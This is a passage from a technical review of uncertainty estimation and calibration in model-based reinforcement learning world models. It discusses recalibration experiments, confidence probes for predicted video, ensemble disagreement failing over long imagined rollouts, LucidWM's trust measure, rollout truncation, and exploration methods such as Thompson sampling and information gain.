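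A planner has to compare policies that the agent has not yet run. Suppose the car's model predicts a 10% risk for every turn, and sharp turns reach the goal sooner. The planner then chooses only sharp turns, and the car touches a hazard in 18% of them. The model is no longer calibrated because the planner has changed the mix of turns, even though the model and the environment are the same as before. Refitting $R$ after each round helps only partly. The data for refitting come from all the policies the agent has used so far, and $R$ takes only the predicted probabilities as input, so it can't distinguish gentle turns from sharp ones if the model has given them the same prediction.

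### Bandits, stock control and a running robot

Malik and colleagues nevertheless found in experiments that recalibration can help. They began with contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a list of features, chooses one of several options and receives a reward. The algorithm LinUCB predicts each option's reward with a linear model and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. The table gives total rewards over 2,000 choices, averaged over ten trials.

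| Data | LinUCB | With recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no real difference on the synthetic data, where the linear model was correct and its confidence bounds were presumably already about right. On real data, where a linear model is too simple, recalibration raised the reward, almost tripling it on Census. The gain on Mushroom is less certain because the error ranges with and without recalibration overlap. Even after recalibration, the Census agent earned only half the possible reward, since correcting the probabilities did not make the linear model more expressive.

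In the second experiment, an agent ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records of 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A neural network with dropout predicted sales for the next five days. The planner tried 5,000 random sequences of orders and carried out the first order of the best one. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% of the goods shipped but more than doubled waste, from 1.0% to 2.2%, which would make it harmful if waste were the harm to limit. The objective was to keep the sum of the two low, and the total loss fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Malik and colleagues describe this as a 14% improvement, but the figures in their table imply about 18% over the uncalibrated model.

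The third experiment used simulated robots and a version of PETS, the planner with an ensemble of probabilistic networks. Malik and colleagues fitted a separate sigmoid curve for each dimension of the state and updated the curves after every trial. On the half-cheetah task, the agent came near the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On the other two tasks, it did at least as well as without recalibration. The plots show the highest reward reached so far, so they hide any bad episodes.

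None of these tasks used images or a cost budget. The paper mentions safety only as a possible extension, noting that if an agent's 90% interval for its next state lies within a safe area but is too narrow, the agent is more likely to fail than predicted.

### Outputs that depend on one another

Malik and colleagues could correct each dimension separately because their model predicted the dimensions independently. They warn that when the predicted dimensions depend on one another, exact recalibration is computationally intractable.

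A model can give correct probabilities for each number it predicts and still give wrong probabilities for a combination of them. Suppose a moving hazard is 0.3 metres from the car's path, and the model predicts the position of each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the two errors are independent, the gap between car and hazard has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres, and the chance of contact is 1.7%. If the errors are always equal and opposite, the standard deviation is 0.2 metres and the chance is 6.7%. The predictions for each position are the same in both cases and can be perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating them separately would not reveal the difference.

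An image has thousands of pixel values. Neighbouring pixels change together when an object moves, and recognising a collision depends on many of them at once. Correcting the joint distribution directly would require knowing how often each combination of values occurs. Even if each of PlaNet's 30 random latent numbers had only ten levels, there would be $10^{30}$ combinations to count.

### Confidence maps for predicted video

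Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, replace the distribution over images with a set of yes-or-no questions. Their model generates video of what a robot arm's camera will see, given a starting frame and a sequence of actions. A small added network, the probe, takes the model's internal features and predicts, for each number $i$ in the compressed video,

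$$\hat q_i = P\big(|\hat x_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\big),$$

the probability that the predicted value $\hat x_i$ lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, $x_i$. Since the answer is simply yes or no, they can train the probe with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. In one version the user chooses $\varepsilon$ when running the model. The method, called C³, needs one pass through the network, whereas an ensemble of video models with billions of weights would be too expensive.

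The earlier *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) gave each text prompt a single uncertainty score, which required generating 100 videos. The standard calibration error needs answers that are either right or wrong, so the paper instead measured whether higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. C³ uses a tolerance to classify answers as right or wrong.

That standard measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. On DROID, a varied set of robot recordings, C³ had an error of 0.073 and a largest gap in any bin of 0.174. Mei, Yin and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories with a physical robot under unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, clutter or objects attached to the gripper. On these, the error was 0.100 and the largest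 gap 0.171. These results are encouraging, although the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution and assumes that training finds the best possible probe.

The confidence values were much less useful for finding errors. On Bridge, another set of robot recordings, their correlation with the error was −0.37 for a probe trained at a fixed tolerance and −0.17 for one with an adjustable tolerance. On DROID it was −0.15. A perfect ranking would give −1. Like the model that predicts 10% for every turn, a probe can be close to calibrated without separating good predictions from bad ones. This is easier when most of each generated video is accurate, as it was here. If 1% of the predicted values belong to a small hazard, and all of them are wrong but have high confidence, the expected calibration error rises by at most 0.01.

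C³ also does not address how errors in different outputs depend on each other. Suppose a plan is safe only if the model is right about all 100 patches along the car's path, and the probe correctly gives the model a 99% chance of being right about each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. If they always occur together, it is 99%. A planner would need an estimate of this dependence, and Mei, Yin and colleagues did not test C³ in a planner. The probe also does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

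*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attached a similar probe to another robot video model. Its predicted risk had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the error of individual patches and about 0.60 with the error of whole tasks. But the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk and the 5% with the largest errors shared only 0.13 of their combined area, so at most about a quarter of the worst patches were flagged. Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide which tasks the model needed more training data for. Average risk is good enough for that purpose, but finding one unsafe object in a frame requires more precision.

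Other reliability scores are not probabilities. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to predict a normalised error for each eight-frame piece of generated video. Such a score can help discard poor predictions, but a score of 0.1 does not mean that anything happens 10% of the time, so one can't compare it with a budget.

All methods that measure error in latent space can also miss hazards that the encoder drops. They compare the predicted features with those the encoder computes from the real next image, so a dropped hazard is missing from both and the measured error is small. For example, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from colour images and uses held-out data to find a set that contains the latent prediction error with a chosen probability. If its encoder drops a hazard, the calibrated set is still narrow.

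### Calibrating one summary at a time

Statisticians have instead reduced the many outputs to one number and calibrated that. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, use several such summaries, including the average of the outputs, their spread and the predicted density at the actual outcome. For each one, they sample from the model, compute the summary for every sample, and check where the summary of the actual outcome ranks among them. They tested a network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians on 18 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. Although they had trained it with a strictly proper scoring rule, it was clearly miscalibrated on most of the datasets. The true distribution gets the best expected score under such a rule, but a model that can't represent that distribution may score best with predictions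 that are sharp and miscalibrated, which could also happen to the C³ probe.

Adding a penalty for miscalibrated summaries to the training loss improved calibration without reducing accuracy. But an image model has many more outputs than these, and a model can be well calibrated on the chosen summaries yet miscalibrated on the one that matters, such as the gap between car and hazard.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, corrected a model of full images, with 196,608 outputs. A normalizing flow turns a vector of random noise into an image by reversible steps, so running it backwards gives the noise vector for a real photograph. If the model is right, the lengths of these vectors follow a known distribution. Dheur and Ben Taieb measured how far the actual lengths departed from that distribution, then stretched or shrank the vectors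 to match it. On photographs of animal faces, the error fell from 0.474 to 0.009, where 0.5 is the worst possible error.

The result is less dramatic than it looks, because a small error in a vector's length is enough to bring the error close to its maximum. In a space of 196,608 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has a length of about 443, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so a vector that is 1% too long is about six standard deviations from the mean. Correcting the length barely changed how well the model fitted test images with the same added noise as its training images. The average number of bits needed to encode an image fell from 5.477 to 5.465 per output. The correction also doesn't change the vector's direction, which contains nearly all the information about what the image shows.

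For a safety limit, the natural summary is the quantity under the limit. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) recalibrates a single number when the model can only produce samples of it. The method corrects the samples for bias, sorts them, and gives the $j$-th of $m$ the weight

$$w_j = \hat C(j/m) - \hat C\big((j-1)/m\big),$$

where $\hat C$ plays the same role as $R$. One could apply it to the car's clearance in 20 imagined rollouts. With $\hat C(0.05) = 0.15$, the rollout with the least clearance would count for 15% instead of 5%. This avoids the problem of dependence between pixels, because each rollout has already combined them into one clearance. But reweighting can't supply an outcome that no rollout contains. If the model never predicts a collision, every weighting of its rollouts gives a risk of zero.

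Modelling the dependence does not calibrate it. In *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) learn the directions in which image features tend to deviate together, for example when a building hides part of the view. They ignore any mismatch along those directions when choosing a drone's route to a goal image. This makes sense for recognising a goal, but a planner that has to avoid hazards could not ignore the same deviations, because the hidden part of the view may contain an obstacle.

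### When the planner changes the data

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much a change of actions can degrade calibration. They took a released DINO-WM model and 192 one-step transitions from a physical robot arm, and found the error threshold that should cover 90% of the model's predictions. The calibration data favoured small movements. They then tested on the same transitions, weighted towards large movements, where the model was less accurate. Coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the shift grew.

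They restored it without retraining the model. Each calibration transition counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would produce it:

$$w(s, a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often it then chooses action $a$. With the exact weights, coverage under the strongest shift was 91.0%. With weights from a classifier that learned to tell old data from new, it was 90.9%.

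In the earlier example, half of the car's turns were sharp. If a new policy makes 90% of them sharp, each recorded sharp turn gets a weight of 1.8 and each gentle one 0.2. The reweighted average risk is 16.4%, which is correct for the new policy, while the unweighted average is 10%. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Under the strongest shift, 500 calibration samples had an effective size of only 73. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5 to limit this reduction, coverage fell to 83.8%.

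The shift in this experiment was an artificial reweighting, whereas a real planner favors plans whose value its model overestimates. The guarantee also covers only single steps, not whole rollouts, and holds only on average over situations. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses the averaging by adjusting the uncertainty to the robot's surroundings, using images whose pixels carry class labels. In simulated planning on four maps, the robot slowed down where uncertainty was high and reached all its subgoals safely. The formal guarantee again covers only one step.

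Reweighting also requires the old data to include everything the new policy might do. If the car has never made a sharp turn at full speed, $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ is zero for that action, so the weight is undefined, and there is no recorded outcome to compare with the model's prediction.

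## Testing whether uncertainty follows error over long predictions

The members of an ensemble predict the next latent state from an imagined state $\hat z_t$ and an action $a_t$, so their disagreement depends only on that state and action. The rollout's error at step $t$ also depends on every earlier prediction. When the car's model wrongly predicts a jump out of the purple rectangle onto open floor, the ensemble members may disagree about that step. At the next step they start from open floor, which is well covered by the training data, so they agree again even though the real car is still in the rectangle.

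In models of measured states, such as joint angles and velocities, disagreement has been a useful indicator of error over whole rollouts. Many methods for images assume that the same holds for latent states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for the RSSM.

### Replaying imagined actions in the simulator

The test requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state. Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer agents on camera images and added five networks that predict the next latent state, plus a decoder that reads the body's position from the latent state. They then proceeded as follows:

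1. Collect latent states from rollouts of the trained policy and rank them by ensemble disagreement. Those with the least serve as familiar starts, and those with the most as unfamiliar ones.
2. From each start, let the model imagine 50 steps without new images while the policy chooses the actions.
3. Make a second rollout in which the encoder corrects the latent state with a new image after every step, so that the model only ever predicts one step ahead.
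4. Start the simulator from the same body position and carry out the same actions.
5. For each step, plot the distance between the decoded and simulated body positions, and the disagreement.

The observation-corrected rollout is a control. It uses the same decoder, so if its error stays low, any extra error in the imagined rollout comes from predicting without images.

Berger and colleagues ran the experiment on four control tasks (cartpole, cheetah, hopper and walker), with five training runs per task. They took ten starts of each kind from each run and generated ten rollouts from each start. Each model step spans two simulator steps, so a rollout covers a tenth of an episode. They tested both a Gaussian RSSM like PlaNet's and a categorical one like those in later versions of Dreamer.

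The two versions behaved alike. From familiar starts, the observation-corrected rollouts stayed accurate, while the error of the imagined rollouts grew steadily. Disagreement stayed low even as this error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the error remained high.

Berger and colleagues also compared the predicted rewards with those the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 random starts per training run. The observation-corrected predictions were accurate, but the imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward.

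The choice of starts limits what the test can show about detection. Berger and colleagues picked the unfamiliar starts because disagreement was high there, so it was likely to fall somewhat afterwards anyway. The procedure also can't find unfamiliar situations where the ensemble's disagreement is low, such as a new hazard that the encoder drops. These objections don't affect the result for familiar starts, where the error grew but disagreement did not.

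### A pull towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues suggest that the RSSM draws its rollouts towards latent states that are common in the training data. The ensemble members agree in those states, whether or not the real system has moved towards similar states.

A toy example shows how this can make disagreement and error move in opposite directions. The state is a single number that measures distance from the familiar region. The real system stays at distance 1, while the model moves its imagined state 30% closer at every step. After $t$ steps the imagined distance is $0.7^t$ and the error is $1 - 0.7^t$. If disagreement is proportional to the imagined distance, it falls by 83% in five steps, while the error rises from 0 to 0.83. The model is stable in the sense of the earlier error bound, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.7, but its imagined distance converges to 0 while the real distance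 stays at 1.

The evidence for such a pull is qualitative. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states of each task's best training run onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the model's average movements. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of arrows. On a similar cheetah task, an ensemble that predicted measured states became unstable instead. Berger and colleagues present these plots as observations rather than definitive findings and leave a formal account of the pull to future work.

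The overestimated rewards may also have another cause. Berger and colleagues point out that a trained agent's familiar states tend to be rewarding, so a pull towards them would raise the predicted reward. But the policy had also learned by maximising imagined reward, so ordinary model exploitation would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

This test did not measure predicted costs. If the car spends most of its training outside hazards, a bias towards familiar states would make the model underestimate costs as well as overestimate rewards in its imagined rollouts.

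The way RSSMs learn might contribute to the pull. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an RSSM cannot revise its inference about an earlier moment when a later image contradicts it. In their example, someone says that a box contains a hamster, but a cat jumps out when the box is opened. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied, but a learner that can't revise its first belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, an RSSM that misjudges the car's position may learn that cars jump from the wrong place to the right one. Neither paper tests whether such learned jumps cause the pull.

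Becker and Neumann found that this restriction inflates the RSSM's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. On a simple linear system with a known transition variance of 0.01, training under the RSSM's assumptions gave a much larger variance, whereas training that could revise past beliefs recovered the true one. They argue that the excess noise prevents overconfident predictions and so partly substitutes for an epistemic estimate. If so, the spread of the RSSM's random part reflects more than randomness in the world.

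Correcting only the inference made the agents worse, and adding dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty did not help. Becker and Neumann therefore built a different model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, which revises past beliefs with exact formulas and uses dropout in its transitions. It matched the RSSM on standard tasks and did better when moving walls hid parts of the image or when most images were missing. Without dropout, it fell behind the RSSM on the standard tasks. Berger and colleagues list this kind of inference among the possible remedies, but suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not be enough. Becker and Neumann's comparisons measured reward, so they don't show whether the new model's uncertainty follows its error over long rollouts.

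### Doubt and trust in LucidWM

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) responds to *Biased Dreams* with LucidWM, a method that estimates how much experience supports each predicted transition and carries that estimate along the rollout.

LucidWM works with categorical latent states, in which each random variable takes one of $K$ classes. An ordinary network outputs only a probability for each class. LucidWM outputs an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each class, which defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the possible lists of class probabilities. With total evidence $S = \sum_i e_i$ and a constant $W$, usually 2, the doubt $u$ and the predicted probabilities are

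$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K}.$$

If the evidence were just a count of past trials, the doubt would be 1 for an untried action, 0.2 after 8 trials and 0.01 after 198. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction, which amounts to a constant doubt of 0.01, even for transitions it has never seen. LucidWM uses 0.01 as its minimum doubt.

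A neural network does not count trials, and the ordinary training loss can't determine $S$, because different values of $S$ can give the same prediction. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero wherever the data do not support it. They prove that this gives an untried action an uncertainty of 1 if each state-action pair has its own evidence. In a real network, all pairs share weights, so the claim rests on experiments instead of the proof.

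Even in the idealised case, doubt is not purely epistemic. Their result implies that if a variable has two classes that occur 30% and 70% of the time, its doubt never falls below 0.6, however many trials the agent makes. The effect should be smaller in DreamerV3's latent state, where each variable has 32 classes and some may never occur after a given action.

LucidWM turns the doubt at each step, averaged over the latent variables, into a trust value and multiplies these along the rollout:

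$$c_k = \frac{1 - u_k}{1 - 0.01}, \qquad C_n = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n.$$

If doubt is 0.05 at every step, trust falls to $(0.95/0.99)^{15} \approx 0.54$ after 15 steps and 0.13 after 50. If doubt is 0.40 for two steps and then returns to 0.01, trust drops to 0.37 and stays there. Because trust is multiplied across steps, it still reflects an early rise in doubt that disagreement at later steps would not show. But if doubt never rises above 0.01, trust remains at 1, however long the rollout or large the error.

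LucidWM replaces the fixed $\lambda$ in Dreamer's training target with $\lambda c_{t+1}$, which gives the value network's estimate more weight after an uncertain step. But this estimate is still based on the imagined next state. If the uncertain step is the false jump out of the purple rectangle, the network estimates the value of being on the open floor on the other side.

### What the bias bound assumes

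Wen and colleagues prove that the trust-weighted target $R_0$ differs from the policy's true value $V$ by a limited amount:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_0] - V\big| \le \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \lambda^j C_j\, \delta_j.$$

Here $H$ is the rollout length and $\delta_j$ is the largest value error the model makes in one step from a state at depth $j$. Lower trust at a doubtful step reduces the weight of later model errors but leaves that step's own error at full weight.

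The bound assumes that the value network already gives the policy's true value in the environment, but the same theorem shows that training brings the network to the policy's value *in the model*. The two are equal only if the model predicts the policy's value correctly. In this idealised analysis, trust therefore changes how quickly the value network learns but not the value it converges to, so an optimistic model would still produce optimistic values.

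Wen and colleagues show that, with an imperfect value network, lowering trust at a step improves the bound only if the weighted average of the model errors after that step exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the value network's error. Uncertainty must also rise before those errors occur. If uncertainty stays at its minimum throughout, as it might in the familiar rollouts of *Biased Dreams*, the bound is the same as for ordinary Dreamer.

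LucidWM can also score a plan before acting by multiplying each predicted reward by the trust at that point. This favours well-supported plans when rewards are positive. But if harm counts as a negative reward, low trust also shrinks the predicted harm, so a designer who wants the car to avoid hazards would need to treat harm separately from reward.

### Falls, mazes and corrupted actions

Wen and colleagues added their method to four world models: DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, and two transformer-based models, EMERALD and OC-STORM. They compared it with seventeen other uncertainty measures across two tests, using eleven of the seventeen in each test.

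In the first test, agents trained in a maze with one room sealed off, and the room was then opened. The table shows how often each measure was higher for an image of the new room than for a familiar image, where 0.5 is chance. The ensemble here has five networks that predict the next latent state, while entropy measures the spread of a single prediction.

| World model | LucidWM | Ensemble disagreement | Entropy |
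|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

With the first two models, the ensemble was less uncertain about the new room than about the rest of the maze. The room had familiar walls in a new arrangement, and the ensemble made confident predictions there. This test measures uncertainty on images the model has already received, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty follows error in an imagined rollout.

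In the second test, which addresses the question more directly, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured how much each uncertainty measure rose. LucidWM's doubt measure rose the most in all 16 combinations of model and task. With DreamerV3 on the cheetah task, it became 2.33 times as high, while ensemble disagreement rose by only 4%. In a related test on the walker task, doubt increased along rollouts of 40 random actions, and by the end it exceeded the 95th percentile for familiar states in nine out of ten rollouts.

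Those rollouts used random actions and moved away from familiar states. In *Biased Dreams*, the trained policy chose the actions and the rollouts moved back towards familiar states. This drift is harder to detect because each step looks ordinary, and the experiments with random actions do not show that LucidWM would detect it.

Wen and colleagues also checked trust directly against prediction error. They imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states per training run and discarded the 20% of predictions with the lowest trust. They compared only predictions at the same depth, because later predictions are usually worse. Averaged over ten runs on four tasks, discarding by trust removed 11.0% of the error, compared with 6.8% for the doubt of a single step and 3.6% for entropy. Trust therefore contains some information about accumulated error beyond the number of steps, but not much. The comparison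 did not include an ensemble.

The doubt value is also not a calibrated probability of error. Over one training run, the one-step prediction error fell by a factor of about 25, but the doubt value only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093.

LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, with a median lead of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions gave no alarm. Wen and colleagues do not say how many alarms occurred without a fall, which anyone using the alarm to stop a robot would need to know.

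In another demonstration, the same agent ran twice through the maze after half of a dead end had been repainted. In one run, it turned round when its uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames, and it reached the goal in 190 steps. In the other, it ignored its uncertainty and took 362 steps. This was a single pair of runs, and the rule used uncertainty about the agent's current observation, not about predictions over a long rollout.

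A larger experiment used Crafter, a survival game with lava and monsters. At every step, the agent simulated eight futures of 15 steps and chose the one with the highest score. Weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 random seeds. This is the most direct evidence that LucidWM prevents harm.

### Stopping a rollout early

A simpler response is to end a rollout as soon as uncertainty crosses a threshold. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) does this with ensembles that predict measured states. Its theory bounds the effect of model error while both the imagined trajectory and the corresponding real one stay where the model is accurate. The algorithm can't observe the real trajectory, so it checks only the imagined one and relies on the two staying close. The RSSM rollouts in *Biased Dreams*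 violate this assumption because the imagined trajectory returns to a region of low disagreement while the real one goes elsewhere.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how much model error has corrupted a rollout and ends the rollout when the corruption is too great. Like multiplied trust, this running total can make high uncertainty at an early step still count at later steps, but it would not help if the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were low from the start.

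Short rollouts also have a drawback, because they make the agent rely more on its value estimates. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents from recorded data and stopped rollouts only when uncertainty exceeded a high quantile of the uncertainty measured on that data. Their rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.86 after 15 steps but only 0.08 after 256.

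That argument holds only if the imagined rewards are more accurate than the value estimates. This can be true with measured states, which Ni and colleagues used. In *Biased Dreams*, the imagined rewards were themselves too high, so longer RSSM rollouts could replace one overestimate with another.

A threshold can also save computation during world model training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) cuts off uncertain training rollouts for a model of a four-legged robot, again using measured states. This took 72% less rollout computation than a fixed length of 32 steps and reduced the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Training can correct a confident mistake because the recordings contain the true next states, but an agent that imagines new behaviour has no such record.

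For camera images, *Intercepting the Future* (2026) stops predicting moving objects when the variance among sampled futures exceeds the 90th percentile of its training values, or after ten steps. That variance comes from repeated samples of one model, so it can be low even when the predictions are wrong.

### Short plans and long imagination

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead depends less on long-range uncertainty, especially if it replans after each image. It would use disagreement at the start of a rollout, which is when *Biased Dreams* found it to be high in the unfamiliar rollouts. An agent that judges a policy by imagining hundreds of steps would rely on disagreement long after it had fallen. Dreamer's 15-step training rollouts lie between these two cases. They are shorter than the test's 50 steps, but the error had already begun to accumulate in the early steps.

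*ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that longer plans can still be worthwhile for agents that work from images. Its agent plans inside an RSSM and uses an ensemble of value networks to set how much less weight later predictions get. On 14 simulated control tasks, a horizon of 15 steps did much better than one of 5, and removing the uncertainty-based weighting lowered scores sharply. But the weighting depends on the ensemble's average value as well as its disagreement, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Du and colleagues also didn't measure whether disagreement followed prediction error.

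Shortening the prediction horizon doesn't help if ensemble disagreement fails to rise when predictions go wrong. In Kwon and colleagues' driving experiment, the imagined states gradually lost information about obstacles. Disagreement among five prediction networks separated scenes with an obstacle from clear ones no better than chance, scoring 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after 15. The result comes from a single trained model. Disagreement also measures unfamiliarity, not danger, so it need not rise for every obstacle. Still, a planner using that ensemble would have had no warning of the lost obstacles, even one step ahead.

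## Using uncertainty to choose what to explore

A world model can predict a hazard only if its training data cover whatever causes it. In the purple-rectangle example, the training data contained no recording of a car entering the rectangle, so the model predicted an impossible escape. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks and found that such errors come mainly from missing data. They then rewarded an agent for going where they predicted errors, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.

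*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes methods that subtract an estimate of the agent's uncertainty from the reward, and others that add it to steer the agent towards uncertainty.

### What random actions miss

PlaNet and Dreamer explore by adding noise to their actions. Suppose the car can reach an unexplored part of the floor only by steering right for 20 steps in a row, and a random command steers right half the time. The chance of success per attempt is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. An episode of 1,000 steps allows 50 separate attempts, so the car would need about 21,000 episodes on average. A 10-step sequence, which allows 100 attempts per episode, would take about ten episodes.

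Adding noise to a trained policy's actions can work even worse. If the policy keeps choosing 0 and the manoeuvre needs an action above 0.5, Dreamer's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, produces one about 5% of the time. It produces five in a row about once in four million attempts. Repeating each action, as PlaNet does, improves the odds but makes control coarser.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of exploring on a cartpole task with rare rewards. An agent that explored with uniformly random actions didn't learn a good enough model. Only the two agents that used the model's uncertainty found a useful policy.

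### Planning over future beliefs

In Bayesian theory, exploration is worthwhile when the agent can use what it learns. The two earlier models of a sharp turn put the risk of ending up in the hazard at 10% and 90%, and they start with equal weight. Suppose a clean turn earns 1 point, a turn into the hazard loses 3, and the long way round earns nothing. The turn is then worth 0.6 points under the first model and −2.6 under the second, which averages to −1. With one lap left, the car can't use what it would learn from the turn, so it should go the long way.

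When more laps remain, the first turn is also an experiment. Half the time it goes well, the first model's weight rises to 0.9, and the turn is worth 0.28 points on every later lap. If it goes badly, the car can avoid the turn afterward. The trial loses 1 point and gains an average of 0.14 points per later lap, so nine laps are enough to justify it.

To plan like this in general, the agent has to treat its belief $b$, the current posterior over models, as part of the state:

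$$V(s, b) = \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a, b)}\big[r + \gamma\, V(s', b')\big],$$

where $b'$ is the posterior after the agent has seen $s'$. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formulation, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A policy that achieves $V$ is Bayes-optimal. It explores only as far as the information is worth its price in reward, but that does not make it harmless. In the example, it chooses a first turn that ends in the hazard half the time.

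Finding this policy is intractable for all but tiny problems. With five actions and five outcomes per step, planning 12 steps ahead involves $25^{12}$ possible histories (about $6 \times 10^{16}$), and each may lead to a different posterior.

### Sampling, optimism and information gain

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. Let $J(\pi, \theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $\theta$. For episode $n$, the agent uses

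$$\theta_n \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}), \qquad \pi_n = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \theta_n).$$

With an ensemble, the agent can pick one member per episode. The car would make the sharp turn in half of its first episodes and, after one clean turn, in 90% of later episodes. Because the agent keeps the same model for a whole episode, it can carry out a long, consistent sequence of actions, which almost never happens with independent noise.

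An optimistic agent instead picks the plausible model that promises the most. As, Sukhija and colleagues define the plausible models as those that stay within a multiple $\beta_n$ of the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ around the mean prediction $\mu_n$:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J(\pi, f), \qquad \mathcal{M}_n = \{f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s, a\},$$

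with the inequality applied to each dimension of the state. Suppose the car counts a model as plausible while its weight is above 5%. After one turn into the hazard, the favourable model still has a weight of 10%, so the car tries again. After a second, the weight is about 1% and it gives up.

Older algorithms implemented optimism by adding a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the reward, where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. After 100 trials, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first. A camera rarely produces the same image twice, so an agent that works from images needs a learned density model to estimate these counts.

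The third rule rewards information itself. The expected information gain of an action is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s,a) = H\big[p(s' \mid s, a, \mathcal{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\, H\big[p(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Shyam and colleagues used to measure disagreement. Before the first turn, the averaged risk is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the car expects to gain 0.53 bits. After one clean turn, the expected gain from another is 0.21 bits.

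Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain tends to zero as data accumulate, provided that the prior gives some weight to models near the truth. An agent that adds this gain to its reward therefore ends up pursuing the original task. For $n$ observations of a function with $d$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha$, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for two inputs, and $2^{118}$ times as much for 232 inputs, the combined size of a PlaNet-sized latent state and the car's two actions. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for images, although this is a worst-case rate for passively collected data, and real latent states may vary in far fewer directions.

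### Plan2Explore

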